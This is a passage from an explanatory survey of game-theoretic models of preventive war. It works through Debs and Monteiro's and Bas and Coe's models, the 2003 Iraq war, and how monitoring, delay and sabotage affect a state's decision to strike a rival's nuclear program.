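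In the running example, with δ = 0.9, D attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.08, so it would attack to stop a certain fall of 0.35. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance of that fall, and that otherwise nothing will change, the expected fall is 0.07 and D waits. Under this simple condition, uncertainty prevents an attack only if it lowers the expected fall enough. If D is unsure how large the fall will be but still expects 0.35 on average, it attacks. A pessimistic government may not lower its estimate because it is uncertain.

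Bas and Schub find support for their model in data on power shifts and wars between states. A Vanderbilt University dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, finds the same pattern with its own measure of uncertainty. Large expected shifts make states more likely to start wars, but the effect shrinks as the shift becomes harder to predict. The dissertation also models a rising state that drags out negotiations until it is stronger. Its rival can't tell stalling from ordinary diplomatic delays, so the shift may be complete before the rival decides to fight.

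The two arguments are compatible, because Debs and Monteiro let R react to D's ignorance. Faint and ambiguous evidence of a program makes D more patient by lowering the loss it expects, but if R knows the evidence will be faint, R also has more reason to start a program. Which effect is larger depends on how easily R can change its own power. Bas and Schub's argument seems more relevant to an economy that grows at its own pace, and Debs and Monteiro's to a secret laboratory.

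### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to end weapons programs that turned out not to exist. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that two rational states could have ended up in the same war, whereas many scholars attribute it to misperception or irrationality in Washington and Baghdad.

In their account, the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any outside attempt to remove him. The expected cost of war was low, given how easily US forces had won in 1991. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then made officials doubt that intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time and fear that Iraq might hand a weapon to terrorists. In the model's terms, their estimate of s fell and their estimate of the harm from a finished program rose.

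Inspectors returned to Iraq late in 2002, after nearly four years away, but their findings were ambiguous. Washington demanded incontrovertible proof that Iraq had disarmed, could not get it, and attacked. The United States did not attack North Korea, although it had a nuclear weapons program. Debs and Monteiro attribute this to the great damage North Korea could have done to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. They also think a North Korean bomb would have changed less than an Iraqi one, because Washington already had few military options against North Korea.

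The political scientist David Lake had already examined the case in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He accepted that Iraq's inability to make a credible promise was a real problem, but argued that bargaining theory could not explain the war because leaders in both countries had deluded themselves. He called for a new theory of war based on how people actually behave.

In a response on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lake questioned whether Washington had been uncertain at all. By 2002, he wrote, everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, Washington was certain when it acted, although it was wrong. He also thought the model overlooked Saddam's behavior. Saddam had obscured the state of his programs for years, in Lake's view to deter Iran and a potentially rebellious Shia majority at home,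 neither of which the two-player model includes.

Debs and Monteiro replied that the important point was that American officials, though not certain that Iraq was arming, could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt. They argued that Saddam had addressed several audiences for more than a decade without provoking an invasion, so his doing so could not explain why war came in 2003. They granted that the administration set an exceptionally high standard for proof that Iraq had no weapons. They left open how much the weapons were the real motive and how much they were a useful argument.

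Whether the model fits depends on what officials believed. In the model, D's evidence never produces a false alarm, so a mistaken war always begins with D finding nothing and attacking anyway. If the administration could not rule out a program, it behaved like D. If it mistook poor evidence for proof, it made an error that the model leaves out, and explaining that error requires a theory of how leaders form beliefs. The high standard of proof fits the first case, and Lake's account of the mood in Washington fits the second. Each may be true of different officials.

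The model has more trouble explaining the dispute over costs. Preventive war makes sense for D only if it is low-cost and effective, and Lake argued that the administration got both wrong. It counted the removal of Saddam as success and ignored the possibility of anarchy afterwards. A critic in the Washington Monthly added that the United States had planned from the outset to occupy and democratize Iraq, which the theory does not explain. A scholar commenting under Lake's post argued the reverse, that Bush disdained nation-building and therefore left the occupation out of the calculation. On that view, a president who expected to rebuild Iraq might have found the war too costly. Debs and Monteiro admit that their framework takes preferences as given and cannot explain why this administration saw an Iraqi bomb as such a momentous change. The model can show that an attack followed from certain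 estimates, but much of the explanation for the 2003 war lies in the estimates themselves.

Lake criticizes the theory's limits but has not given up on bargaining as a way to think about war. In *Paradigm Shift* (2025), Lake and Wan describe the idea that war is a failure of bargaining as the field's new paradigm.

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate, raised a different objection. By the middle of February 2003 the United States had 100,000 troops in Kuwait, and Saddam could no longer doubt that it was serious about going to war. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later wrote that his Iraqi counterparts then became "almost frantic in submitting material". Spaniel argued that if a lack of information had been the obstacle to a settlement, this was the time for Washington to negotiate, but it pressed on with the war.

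Spaniel also pointed out that inspections make a secret program more expensive as well as easier to detect. The most likely sites are the cheapest ones, and inspectors take those away, so R has to pay more to build elsewhere. In the model, inspections therefore raise both m and s, which makes the condition (1 − s)δΔ ≤ m easier to meet. With a detection rate of 50 percent, R would give up its program if inspections raised its cost from 0.1 to 0.16. Monitoring that misses half of all programs could therefore be enough to prevent war, provided that it makes hiding expensive.

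Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix's reports to the UN had stayed ambiguous until the war began, whatever he wrote in his memoirs. They added that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no program, doubts about detecting a future one might have been enough for war. This reply protects the theory, but no government can be sure of detecting every future program, so uncertainty alone can't explain why the United States invaded in 2003 and not in other years. Their explanation therefore depends on their claim that September 11 made American leaders trust their intelligence much less, and that Iraq's cooperation in the last weeks could do little to restore that trust.

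## How a state watches a program and decides when to strike

In Debs and Monteiro's model, D must work out whether R has a program at all. Often, though, a government already knows that a rival is working on a weapon and must judge, sometimes over many years, how far the work has progressed. Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the source of the running example, covers this situation. R's program advances by chance, and D sees its progress only occasionally. D tolerates the program for a while, then attacks either because it has found proof of progress or because it has heard nothing for too long.

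### One period of the game

The program has two stages. In the first, R learns to make bomb material, for example by enriching uranium. In the second, it designs and builds a working weapon. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the model written with Bas, sets out each period as follows:

1. With probability σ, D learns which stage the program is in. Otherwise it learns nothing.
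2. D attacks or proposes a division of the benefit, and R accepts the offer or fights.
3. If there is no war, R decides whether to invest in the program.
4. An investment in the first stage takes R into the second with probability ε. Once there, R finishes a weapon with probability λ in each period. A lucky R can do both in one period.

Coe thinks of a period as lasting between three months and a year, roughly the time the United States would need to weigh new intelligence and mount an attack. The game ends when a war starts or R finishes a weapon. Both states learn at once that the weapon is finished, perhaps because R tests it. D's chance of winning a war then falls from 0.9 to 0.55, and D settles for 0.56 of the benefit in every later period.

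In the running example, Bas and Coe set ε = 0.4 and λ = 0.0625, so R takes an average of 2.5 periods to master the first stage and 16 to master the second.

### Why R always invests

R invests in every period when the two states have no deal, meaning that D's treatment of R does not depend on whether R invests. A finished weapon would raise R's share to 0.44. Without a program, R could not insist on more in peace than the 0.09 per period it expects from war. The program costs nothing in this model, so R loses nothing by trying.

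Bas and Coe prove that R never stops just short of the second stage, although D attacks if it finds the program in that stage. Stopping would only postpone R's chance of a weapon, and even an attack would leave R no worse off than if it had never tried.

In Debs and Monteiro's game, R never starts an open program, because it would have to pay for something that D would then destroy. Their condition for R to hold back is (1 − s)δΔ ≤ m. If the program is free, this condition fails whenever D might miss it. Coe reports that making R pay for the program leaves the main results unchanged, but makes war more likely when there is no deal, because the expense uses up part of what the two states save by not fighting.

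D benefits while R still hopes to get a weapon, because war would end that chance and R accepts worse terms than it otherwise would to avoid it. In the running example, if D learns the program's stage 30 percent of the time (σ = 0.3), D can keep the whole benefit until the game ends. R gets nothing in the meantime but still prefers this to war.

### When silence becomes a reason to attack

Suppose first that D knows the program is in the second stage. If it waits one more period, it gets the whole benefit, 1, instead of the 0.85 it expects from war, so it gains 0.15. But R may finish the weapon in the meantime. D's long-run total would then be 5.6 instead of 8.5, a loss of 2.9, or 2.61 in today's terms. The chance of this is 0.0625, so the expected loss is 0.163. That is more than 0.15, and D attacks. In general, D attacks a program it knows to be in the second stage if

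**δλ(Δ − cD − cR)/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + cD.**

If the weapon were certain to arrive next period, λ would be 1 and this would be the condition for war over a known power shift. If the condition fails, D never attacks, and R eventually gets its weapon.

Usually D does not know the stage. It has to estimate it from the number of silent periods, i, since it last knew that the program was in the first stage. Two facts pull against each other. R has been trying all this time, so it may well have moved on, but it has not produced a weapon, which suggests that it may not have. Bas and Coe combine them in one formula:

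**Chance that R is in the second stage = S / [S + (1 − ε)^i], where S is the sum of (1 − ε)^(i − j) × ε × (1 − λ)^j for j = 1 to i.**

The term (1 − ε)^i is the chance that R has failed at the first stage every time. Each term in S covers a case where R is still in the second stage, having failed at the first stage i − j times, then succeeded, and then tried for a weapon j times without finishing one.

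After one silent period, there is a 0.6 chance that R is still in the first stage and a 0.4 × 0.9375 = 0.375 chance that it is in the second. With the remaining probability of 0.025, R would have gone straight through to a weapon, and D would know. D therefore puts the chance that R is in the second stage at 0.375/0.975, or 38 percent. Silence is equally likely in both stages, so the monitoring rate σ does not appear in this calculation and D's suspicion grows only because time passes.

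D compares the expected loss from waiting with the gain. The gain is now slightly more than 0.15, because D may learn next period that the program is still in the first stage, in which case it need not attack. With σ = 0.3 the figures are:

| Silent periods | Chance that R is in the second stage | Gain from waiting one more period | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.065 |
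| 1 | 38% | 0.167 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.161 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.153 | 0.154 |

After the fifth silent period, the loss exceeds the gain, and D attacks without proof. Bas and Coe call the number of silent periods that D tolerates the waiting time, k, which is 5 here. A report that the program is still in the first stage resets D's estimate to zero and restarts the count.

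D's estimate does not always approach certainty. If the second stage is easier than the first, a program that reached it long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now, so the absence of a weapon still reassures D. With ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the estimate never rises above 43 percent, and D may never be suspicious enough to attack without proof.

According to Coe, the basic pattern holds even with false reports or extra stages. If D's intelligence sometimes places an advanced program in the first stage, a first-stage report lowers D's suspicion but doesn't remove it. If the intelligence sometimes reports a first-stage program as advanced, D may want a second report before it attacks. Both kinds of error make D more likely to attack a program that has made little progress, which brings the model closer to Lake's view of Iraq, in which Washington trusted bad evidence.

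### How chance decides the outcome

With σ = 0.3, R gets a weapon before D acts about 15 percent of the time. D finds proof and attacks 66 percent of the time, and attacks on suspicion the other 19 percent. Both states' military power and costs of war are the same in every case, so the outcomes differ only because of R's luck in developing a weapon and D's luck in finding out about it. Bas and Coe argue that such chance events determine how these confrontations end.

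Coe describes four paths and gives a historical example of each. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it tested a bomb in 1949, sooner than American officials expected. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Syrian one in 2007 after learning how far each had got. In the 1990s the United States prepared several times for war with Iraq, until inspectors showed that the suspected programs remained rudimentary. Coe suggests the conflict between Egypt and Israel in the 1960s as an example of an attack made on suspicion alone, when Egypt may have feared that Israel nearly had the bomb.

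Two of the matches are weak. Israel fired first in the 1967 war, so that war can't be an Egyptian attack on suspicion. The 2016 appendix, unlike the dissertation, classifies the Iraqi and Syrian programs as clearly in the first stage, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. On that reading, Israel attacked programs it knew were at an early stage. In the model, D does this only if even a first-stage program is too dangerous to tolerate. How the model fits these cases therefore depends a good deal on where one draws the line between the stages.

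A crisis also passes only under particular conditions. In the running example, after four silent periods D has only a 3 percent chance of hearing next that the program is still in the first stage, because R has probably moved on by then. A confrontation like the one with Iraq in the 1990s is more likely when the first stage is hard to complete.

A mistaken war here is one in which D attacks while R's program is still in the first stage. Unlike in Debs and Monteiro's model, R is trying to get a weapon, but D could safely have waited. D might therefore regret the war, even though it was right to attack given what it knew. Such wars are only about 2 percent of all outcomes in the running example, because D is 90 percent sure before it acts on suspicion. Coe finds that the chance can be quite high for other plausible numbers.

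### What shortens the wait

D waits less if it has more to lose from a weapon or less to lose from a war. In the table, one number changes at a time and σ stays at 0.3. The values in the last column are included in the column before it.

| Case | Waiting time (k) | R gets a weapon | D attacks on proof | D attacks on suspicion | D's attack is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5 | 15% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
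| Larger power shift (p' = 0.50) | 3 | 10% | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Cheaper war for D (cD = 0.03) | 2 | 7% | 31% | 62% | 24% |
| Smaller power shift (p' = 0.60) | D never attacks | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing D's cost of war from 0.05 to 0.03 cuts the wait from five periods to two. R is then half as likely to get a weapon, but the chance of a mistaken war rises from 2 percent to 24 percent. So a government that improves its ability to strike, for instance by buying better bombers, may fight more unnecessary wars.

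Missile defenses can have the opposite effect. If they raised D's chance of winning against a nuclear-armed R from 0.55 to 0.60, preventing R from getting a weapon would no longer be worth a war, and D would tolerate even a program it knew was in the second stage. Coe concludes that if the United States were better able to fight a nuclear-armed opponent, war might become less likely and the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

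Small changes often don't affect when D attacks. With p' at 0.54 instead of 0.55, D still waits five periods, because it can attack only at the start of a period and the change is too small to move the decision a whole period forward. Bas and Coe defend this as realistic, arguing that a government that has decided to live with a program turns to other business until time has passed or news arrives, because reopening the question takes a lot of work.

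### What better monitoring does

Better monitoring increases the chance that D catches the program in the second stage and attacks in time. It also increases the chance that D finds the program in the first stage and lets it continue, which gives R more attempts. Which effect is larger depends on how long D is prepared to wait, as Bas and Coe show with two extreme cases.

If D attacks at the first silence (k = 1), R can succeed only by passing through both stages in a single period, which has a chance of ελ. If it fails and D learns that the program is still in the first stage, R gets another try. The chance that R ever gets a weapon is

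**ελ / [1 − (1 − ε)σ],**

which rises with σ. For the running example's values of ε and λ, it goes from 2.7 percent at σ = 0.1 to 5.4 percent at σ = 0.9. News can only help R here, because D would have attacked without it.

If D never attacks without proof (k = ∞), R eventually reaches the second stage. It then either finishes the weapon, with chance λ per period, or fails to finish it and D catches it, with chance (1 − λ)σ. The chance that R gets a weapon is

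**λ / (λ + σ − λσ),**

which falls with σ, from 40 percent at σ = 0.1 to 7 percent at σ = 0.9.

The running example lies between the two extremes, and D's waiting time also changes with σ:

| Chance that D learns the stage (σ) | Waiting time (k) | R gets a weapon | D attacks on proof | D attacks on suspicion | D's attack is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 17% | 50% | 34% | 3% |
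| 30% | 5 | 15% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| 50% | 6 | 12% | 86% | 2% | under 1% |
| 90% | 5 | 7% | 93% | under 1% | under 1% |

Raising σ from 10 to 20 percent makes a weapon slightly more likely. If D still attacked after four silent periods, the chance of a weapon would fall to 14 percent, but D waits for a fifth because it now expects to learn more by waiting. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, describes the reassured state as complacent. That doesn't quite fit the model, because D judges the risk correctly and accepts more of it when waiting becomes more attractive.

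Beyond that point, better monitoring makes a weapon less likely but raises the total chance of war, from 83 percent at σ = 0.2 to 93 percent at σ = 0.9. Mistaken wars almost disappear. Coe thinks σ is realistically between 10 and 50 percent per period, because American intelligence is unlikely to get definitive information on a program more than once every two years.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, R gives up its program once D's monitoring is good enough, but in Bas and Coe's model R never gives up, so better information mainly helps D time its attack. Monitoring reduces conflict only if it can change what R does, which requires that R either loses something if its program fails or gains something by stopping.

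In the last row, at 90 percent, D waits five periods again, one fewer than at 50 percent. When D is almost sure to catch the program, R expects to gain less from seeking a weapon, so D has to give R a small share to keep it from fighting, which makes waiting less profitable. Bas and Coe found such a reversal extremely rare in their simulations. The running example uses numbers from a figure they drew to show that it can happen.

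### Does a weapon or an attack settle the matter?

Bas and Coe assume that a weapon ends all risk of war, because power then stops shifting. Their earlier *Arms Diffusion and War* allows for wars after the weapon has arrived, and in that model the expectation of a later war makes a preventive one more likely. Similarly, in the running example, if a nuclear-armed R caused crises that lowered D's expected payoff by 0.05 per period, and nothing else changed, D would attack after three silent periods instead of five.

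They also assume that D learns of a finished weapon at once. In their appendix, they note that nobody knows for certain when Israel and Pakistan got their first nuclear weapons, and that by 2001 the United States had concluded that North Korea had had them since the mid-1990s. If R can finish a weapon in secret, the absence of a test should reassure D less than it does in the formula.

Silence is also a matter of luck in the model, and Coe acknowledges leaving out a state's decision to reveal or conceal its program. A state still in the first stage has good reason to let its rival see the program, since this resets D's count, and a state in the second stage has good reason to hide it. Suppose D learns of a first-stage program half the time but of a second-stage program only a tenth of the time. After one silent period, its estimate would then be 53 percent, not 38. But a state may have other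 reasons for keeping quiet, as Saddam Hussein perhaps did, and then inferring a second-stage program from its silence can lead D into a mistaken war.

Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026. Iran had also told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about an enrichment plant at Isfahan but had never let it inside. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was increasingly worried about the plant. The attack lowered σ, which Bas and Coe's model cannot represent because in their game no program is left to watch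 after an attack.

The assumption that an attack permanently ends a nuclear program has the least support in the historical record. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes repeated attacks on a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War. Both cases include attacks made during a wider war, which Bas and Coe set aside. Chicago Policy Review explains that an ongoing war can greatly reduce the burden of attacking a nuclear program.

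A successful strike doesn't always end a program. In their historical data, Bas and Coe count Iraq's program after Israel's 1981 strike as a new one that had to start again from the first stage, and they treat Iran's the same way after Iraq's attacks on the Bushehr reactor during the Iran-Iraq War. Coe grants that even a defeated state eventually regains its sovereignty and can decide again whether to build a bomb.

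In the running example, an attack is worth 8.5 to D if R cannot rebuild its program. Tolerating a program that D knows is in the second stage is worth 8.42. If the prospect of R's rebuilding reduced the value of an attack by just over 1 percent, D would do better to let R have the weapon.

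## When slowing a program prevents war and when it does not

A government that wants neither to attack a rival's weapons program nor to let it succeed usually tries to slow it through measures such as sabotage, export controls and sanctions. In the running example, attacking a program in its second stage is worth 8.5 to D and tolerating it is worth 8.42, and a modest delay can sometimes close this small gap. But Bas and Coe warn that policies meant to delay nuclear programs may instead encourage proliferation, and in simpler models a delay may only change the date of the war. The result depends on whether the delay postpones the fall in D's power, spreads it over more time, or makes it less likely in any one period.

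### A jump that comes later

Suppose D's chance of winning will drop from 0.9 to 0.55 on a date both states know. With one period to go, war is worth 8.5 to D and the best credible peace is worth 6.04, so D attacks. Now suppose sabotage delays the drop by five periods. This case is not in Fearon's article, but the result follows from his condition.

D no longer has a reason to attack today. Its chance of winning stays at 0.9 until the jump, and each period of peace saves the 0.06 that fighting would waste. D makes the offers, so it can take 0.91 in each period. Five such periods followed by a war are worth about 8.75 to D, compared with 8.5 for fighting at once. But in the last period before the jump, D attacks because it again faces a choice between 8.5 from attacking and 6.04 from waiting.

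R can't prevent the war by making concessions during the delay. By the last period, D has consumed whatever R handed over in the first five and faces the same choice as before. A delay of twenty periods would therefore only postpone the war by twenty periods.

Delaying war is still useful because it gives the two states more years of peace, during which R's government may fall or inspections may become possible. The model leaves out such changes, so it treats a delay that allows time for diplomacy the same as one that nobody uses.

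### A rise spread over many periods

Now suppose that D's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.55 in n equal steps, one per period. This might describe a growing economy, or a state that builds up its arsenal slowly. D compares war today with the best peace that R could offer. At most, R could let D have the whole benefit for n periods and then p' + cR in every later period, so D attacks if

(p − cD)/(1 − δ) > (1 − δ^n)/(1 − δ) + δ^n(p' + cR)/(1 − δ).

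Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ^n(1 − p' − cR) > 1 − p + cD.**

With n = 1, this is the condition for a shift that arrives next period. In the example, the right side is 0.15 and the left side is 0.44 × 0.9^n, which is 0.153 for ten periods and 0.138 for eleven. Lasting peace is therefore possible only if the rise takes eleven periods or more.

The derivation leaves out the possibility that D waits and attacks later. With ten steps, D would get at most 1 from waiting one period, and war would then be worth only 8.15, for a discounted total of at most 8.335. Attacking immediately is worth 8.5, and waiting longer is no better, so D attacks at once.

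The derivation also assumes that R will accept getting nothing until its rise is complete, although R can threaten to fight as soon as it is strong enough. With eleven steps, R would insist on a share from the eighth period on, which lowers the value of the best peace from 8.62 to 8.504. That is still just above 8.5, so peace survives.

Spreading out the shift can thus prevent a war that postponing it would only delay. If D's power drops on a fixed date, D can wait until then at full strength. A gradual decline weakens D as it waits, so in this example it either attacks at the start or never does.

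Powell traced preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slower shifts can also cause war if they persist over many periods. In the example's ten-step case, D's chance falls by only 0.035 per period, less than half the 0.077 that a single fall would need to cause war. D still attacks because it adds up all the future falls.

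As δ approaches 1, so does δ^n, and the condition becomes p − p' > cD + cR, which does not depend on the number of periods. A very patient D would therefore attack to stop any total fall greater than 0.06, even one that took a century.

Kocher notes that the growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s never worried the United States. This doesn't contradict Krainin, because neither country turned its wealth into a powerful military. If the total fall in America's chance of winning a war was smaller than the costs of fighting, the model predicts peace no matter how fast the shift happened. A better test would be a slow rise that would end in military parity.

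### A weapon that may arrive at any time

Nuclear programs rarely have a known completion date. Suppose that D knows R's program is in the second stage. Under Bas and Coe's condition from the last section, waiting one more period gains D 0.15 and costs it 2.61 if the weapon arrives, which has probability λ. D therefore attacks if

λ > 0.15/2.61 = 0.0575.

If a period is a year, D attacks a program when the program's yearly chance of success is above about 5.7 percent and tolerates it otherwise.

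If R has the same chance λ of succeeding in every period, D never faces a last chance to attack, as it would if the weapon were due on a fixed date. After a period in which R fails, its program is no closer to success than before, so D faces the same choice again. If D was willing to wait once, it will keep waiting, and slowing the program enough to bring λ below the threshold removes the danger of war altogether. In the running example, λ is 0.0625, so R needs 16 periods on average. Slowing the program so that it needs 18 would raise D's value of tolerating it from 8.42 to 8.53, and D would no longer want to attack. R would then be certain to get its weapon eventually.

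A slowdown that leaves λ above the threshold doesn't prevent war. If sabotage cuts λ from 50 to 10 percent, R's program takes ten periods on average to succeed instead of two, but D still attacks immediately.

D tolerates a steady rise that takes eleven periods, but it tolerates a program of uncertain length only if the program takes more than 17 periods on average, because the weapon may come early. At that threshold, R has a 45 percent chance of succeeding within ten periods.

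### How much slower is slow enough?

The answer depends heavily on δ. This table gives both thresholds for four values of δ, with the other numbers from the running example unchanged. The second column accounts for the share R would demand before its rise was complete.

| δ | Shortest steady rise that allows peace | Highest chance per period of a weapon that D tolerates | Average time to a weapon at that chance |
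|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 periods | 12.9% | 8 periods |
| 0.90 | 11 periods | 5.7% | 17 periods |
| 0.95 | 23 periods | 2.7% | 37 periods |
| 0.99 | 115 periods | 0.5% | 191 periods |

Delay reduces D's incentive to attack because D cares less about losses that are further away. A loss ten periods from now counts for 35 percent of its full size at δ = 0.9, but for 90 percent at δ = 0.99. For a very patient state, hardly any realistic delay would be long enough to prevent war.

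Bas and Coe consider only fairly high values of δ plausible, and they derive their general results for values close to 1. If δ is that high, slowing a program would have to prevent war mostly by changing something other than the date of the loss, for instance by giving R time to reconsider. A leader who thinks only as far as the next election may be closer to the first row.

### Slowing a program that D can only partly observe

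When D does not know which stage the program is in, a delay also affects what D infers from silence, and so how long D is willing to wait. Bas and Coe state their results for programs that speed up, but the reverse results hold for programs that slow down.

If the second stage becomes slightly harder, D's waiting time, k, stays the same. R has the same number of attempts, but each is less likely to succeed, so a weapon becomes less likely and war more likely. If the second stage becomes much harder, D generally waits longer. This gives R more attempts, which usually outweighs the lower chance of success in each, so a weapon becomes more likely and war less likely.

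The figures in the next two tables come from solving Bas and Coe's model with the running example's values and a 30 percent chance that D learns the stage in each period. Bas and Coe do not publish these figures. In the first table, the second stage gets harder from top to bottom. The war column includes the mistaken wars, and the last column gives the average number of peaceful periods before a war or a weapon.

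| Chance of completing the second stage (λ) | Waiting time (k) | R gets a weapon | War | Mistaken war | Peaceful periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5% | 95% | 51% | 1.2 |
| 9% | 2 | 10% | 90% | 24% | 2.2 |
| 8% | 2 | 9% | 91% | 24% | 2.3 |
| 7% | 3 | 12% | 88% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 6.25% (running example) | 5 | 15% | 85% | 2% | 3.8 |
| 5% | D never attacks | 100% | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |

When the program slows from 10 to 9 percent, D becomes willing to wait for a second silent period. R's chance of getting a weapon then doubles, even though its program is slower. The increase is this large because D had been waiting for only one silent period, so a second gives R many more chances relative to what it had. Mistaken wars fall by half, because D waits longer before it acts on suspicion. When the program slows further, from 9 to 8 percent, D still waits for two periods, and R's chance of getting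 a weapon falls slightly.

At 5 percent the program falls below the 5.7 percent threshold, and D would not attack even if it could prove that R was in the second stage. Slowing the program from 6.25 to 5 percent would therefore raise the chance of an eventual weapon from 15 to 100 percent. Whether the slowdown is a success depends on how one compares a war today with a nuclear rival two decades from now. D is better off, since it goes to war only when it prefers war to waiting.

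The first stage works somewhat differently, as the second table shows. Here λ stays at 6.25 percent.

| Chance of completing the first stage (ε) | Waiting time (k) | R gets a weapon | War | Mistaken war | Peaceful periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 9% | 91% | 9% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 14% | 86% | 2% | 3.1 |
| 40% (running example) | 5 | 15% | 85% | 2% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 5 | 14% | 86% | 5% | 4.5 |
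| 20% | 6 | 14% | 86% | 7% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 15 | 18% | 82% | under 1% | 11.8 |

If ε falls from 40 to 30 percent, D still attacks after five silent periods. A weapon becomes slightly less likely, as it did when the second stage became slightly harder. But mistaken wars become more than twice as likely, because the program is more often still in its first stage when D attacks. Slightly slowing the second stage does not make mistaken wars more likely, because whether R is still in the first stage depends only on ε.

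A slower program gives D a reason to wait longer before attacking. At 30 percent, however, R expects so little from its program that D has to give it a small share to keep it from fighting, about 0.03 in the last period before the attack. Giving up this share roughly cancels the benefit of the slower program.

Cutting the first stage's chance of success from 60 to 10 percent only doubles the chance of a weapon and lowers the chance of war from 91 to 82 percent. It mainly prolongs peace, from an average of two periods to almost 12. In this example, slowing the first stage works much like postponing a jump, in that it delays the confrontation but usually doesn't prevent it. Only a second stage below the threshold removes D's reason to attack.

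Both tables also suggest that R may not want to speed up its program. A supplier that helped R raise ε from 40 to 60 percent would cut R's chance of getting a weapon from 15 to 9 percent, because D would attack after two silent periods instead of five.

### Exceptions

Slowing a program can make D less patient. Bas and Coe find that slowing the second stage can do this if the first stage is hard and the second is about equally hard. Hearing nothing reassures D more when the second stage is easy, so making that stage harder removes some of that reassurance.

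Their example uses ε = 0.2, δ = 0.8 and an 82.5 percent chance in each period that D learns R's stage. With λ = 0.3, D's estimate that R is in the second stage never rises above 58 percent, however long the silence lasts. With λ = 0.2, the estimate approaches certainty. In the model's solution, D waits for nine silent periods when λ = 0.3 and eight when λ = 0.2.

This exception would hardly matter in practice. It makes a difference only after eight silent periods in a row, and with such good monitoring the chance of that is about one in a million. Bas and Coe also found cases in which a slower first stage makes D attack sooner, but these were very rare in their simulations.

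A more important limitation is that R's program is free in their model, so R never gives up, however slow its progress. In Debs and Monteiro's game, R has to pay for its program, which suggests another way for delay to prevent war. If the program costs 0.1, the detection rate is 50 percent, and D never attacks without proof, R gains 0.16 on average from arming in secret, so it has an incentive to try.

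Suppose the weapon takes two periods instead of one, and D has a separate 50 percent chance of catching the program in each. R would escape detection only a quarter of the time, and its reward would come a period later. Its expected gain falls to 0.25 × 0.81 × 0.35 = 0.07, less than the program costs, so R doesn't start. This extension is rough because it assumes that D's two searches are independent. If D misses a well-hidden site once, it will probably miss it again, so the second search adds less.

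### When the chance to attack is about to pass

So far, D could always attack later. But a government may believe that it has to attack now or never, perhaps because R is moving its program underground or buying better air defenses. Bas and Coe's appendix doesn't cover this case, but its formulas are enough to work it out. Assume that D cannot attack from next period on and keeps the whole benefit until the weapon arrives.

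If the weapon's arrival date is known, the many-period condition applies again, where n is now the number of periods between D's last chance to attack and the weapon's arrival. In the running example, D attacks at its last chance if the weapon is at most ten periods away, and not otherwise. A delay can therefore prevent war here even though power shifts in a single jump, because D can no longer wait until just before the jump to attack.

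If the weapon arrives by chance and D knows that the program is in the second stage, the threshold is still 5.7 percent, because D would face the same choice in the next period anyway. But D is much less willing to wait if it doesn't know the stage. Normally it can wait for news and attack if the news is bad. Without that option, attacking is better once the chance that R is in the second stage exceeds 59 percent. D reaches that level after two periods without news, whereas it would otherwise wait for five.

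Some conditions that favor an attack recur. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) lists clear summer nights among the conditions that made June 2025 a good time for Israel to strike. Summer returns every year, so the weather is a reason to attack in June rather than December but a weak reason not to wait a year. The article also says that Israel gained legal cover from a resolution of June 12, in which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared that Iran was violating the Nonproliferation Treaty. That cover might have been harder to get again if Iran had started to cooperate.

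Slowing a program can also shorten the time in which D is able to attack it. Suppose that R's weapon is due in six periods and that D can strike at any time before then. D will wait five periods and attack in the last one. Now suppose that sabotage delays the weapon by three periods but also leads R to bury its facilities before the next period begins, so that D must attack now or lose the chance. Attacking is worth 8.5 to D and letting the chance pass is worth 8.30, so D attacks at once, five periods earlier than it would have without the sabotage.

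## Sabotage, limited strikes and sanctions as alternatives to war

In the models discussed so far, D either attacks R or accepts its rise, and whatever slows R's program costs D nothing. In practice, governments have to pay for sabotage, limited strikes and sanctions, and their rivals react to them. Several newer models give D these options to test whether they make war less likely.

### A small attack in place of a war

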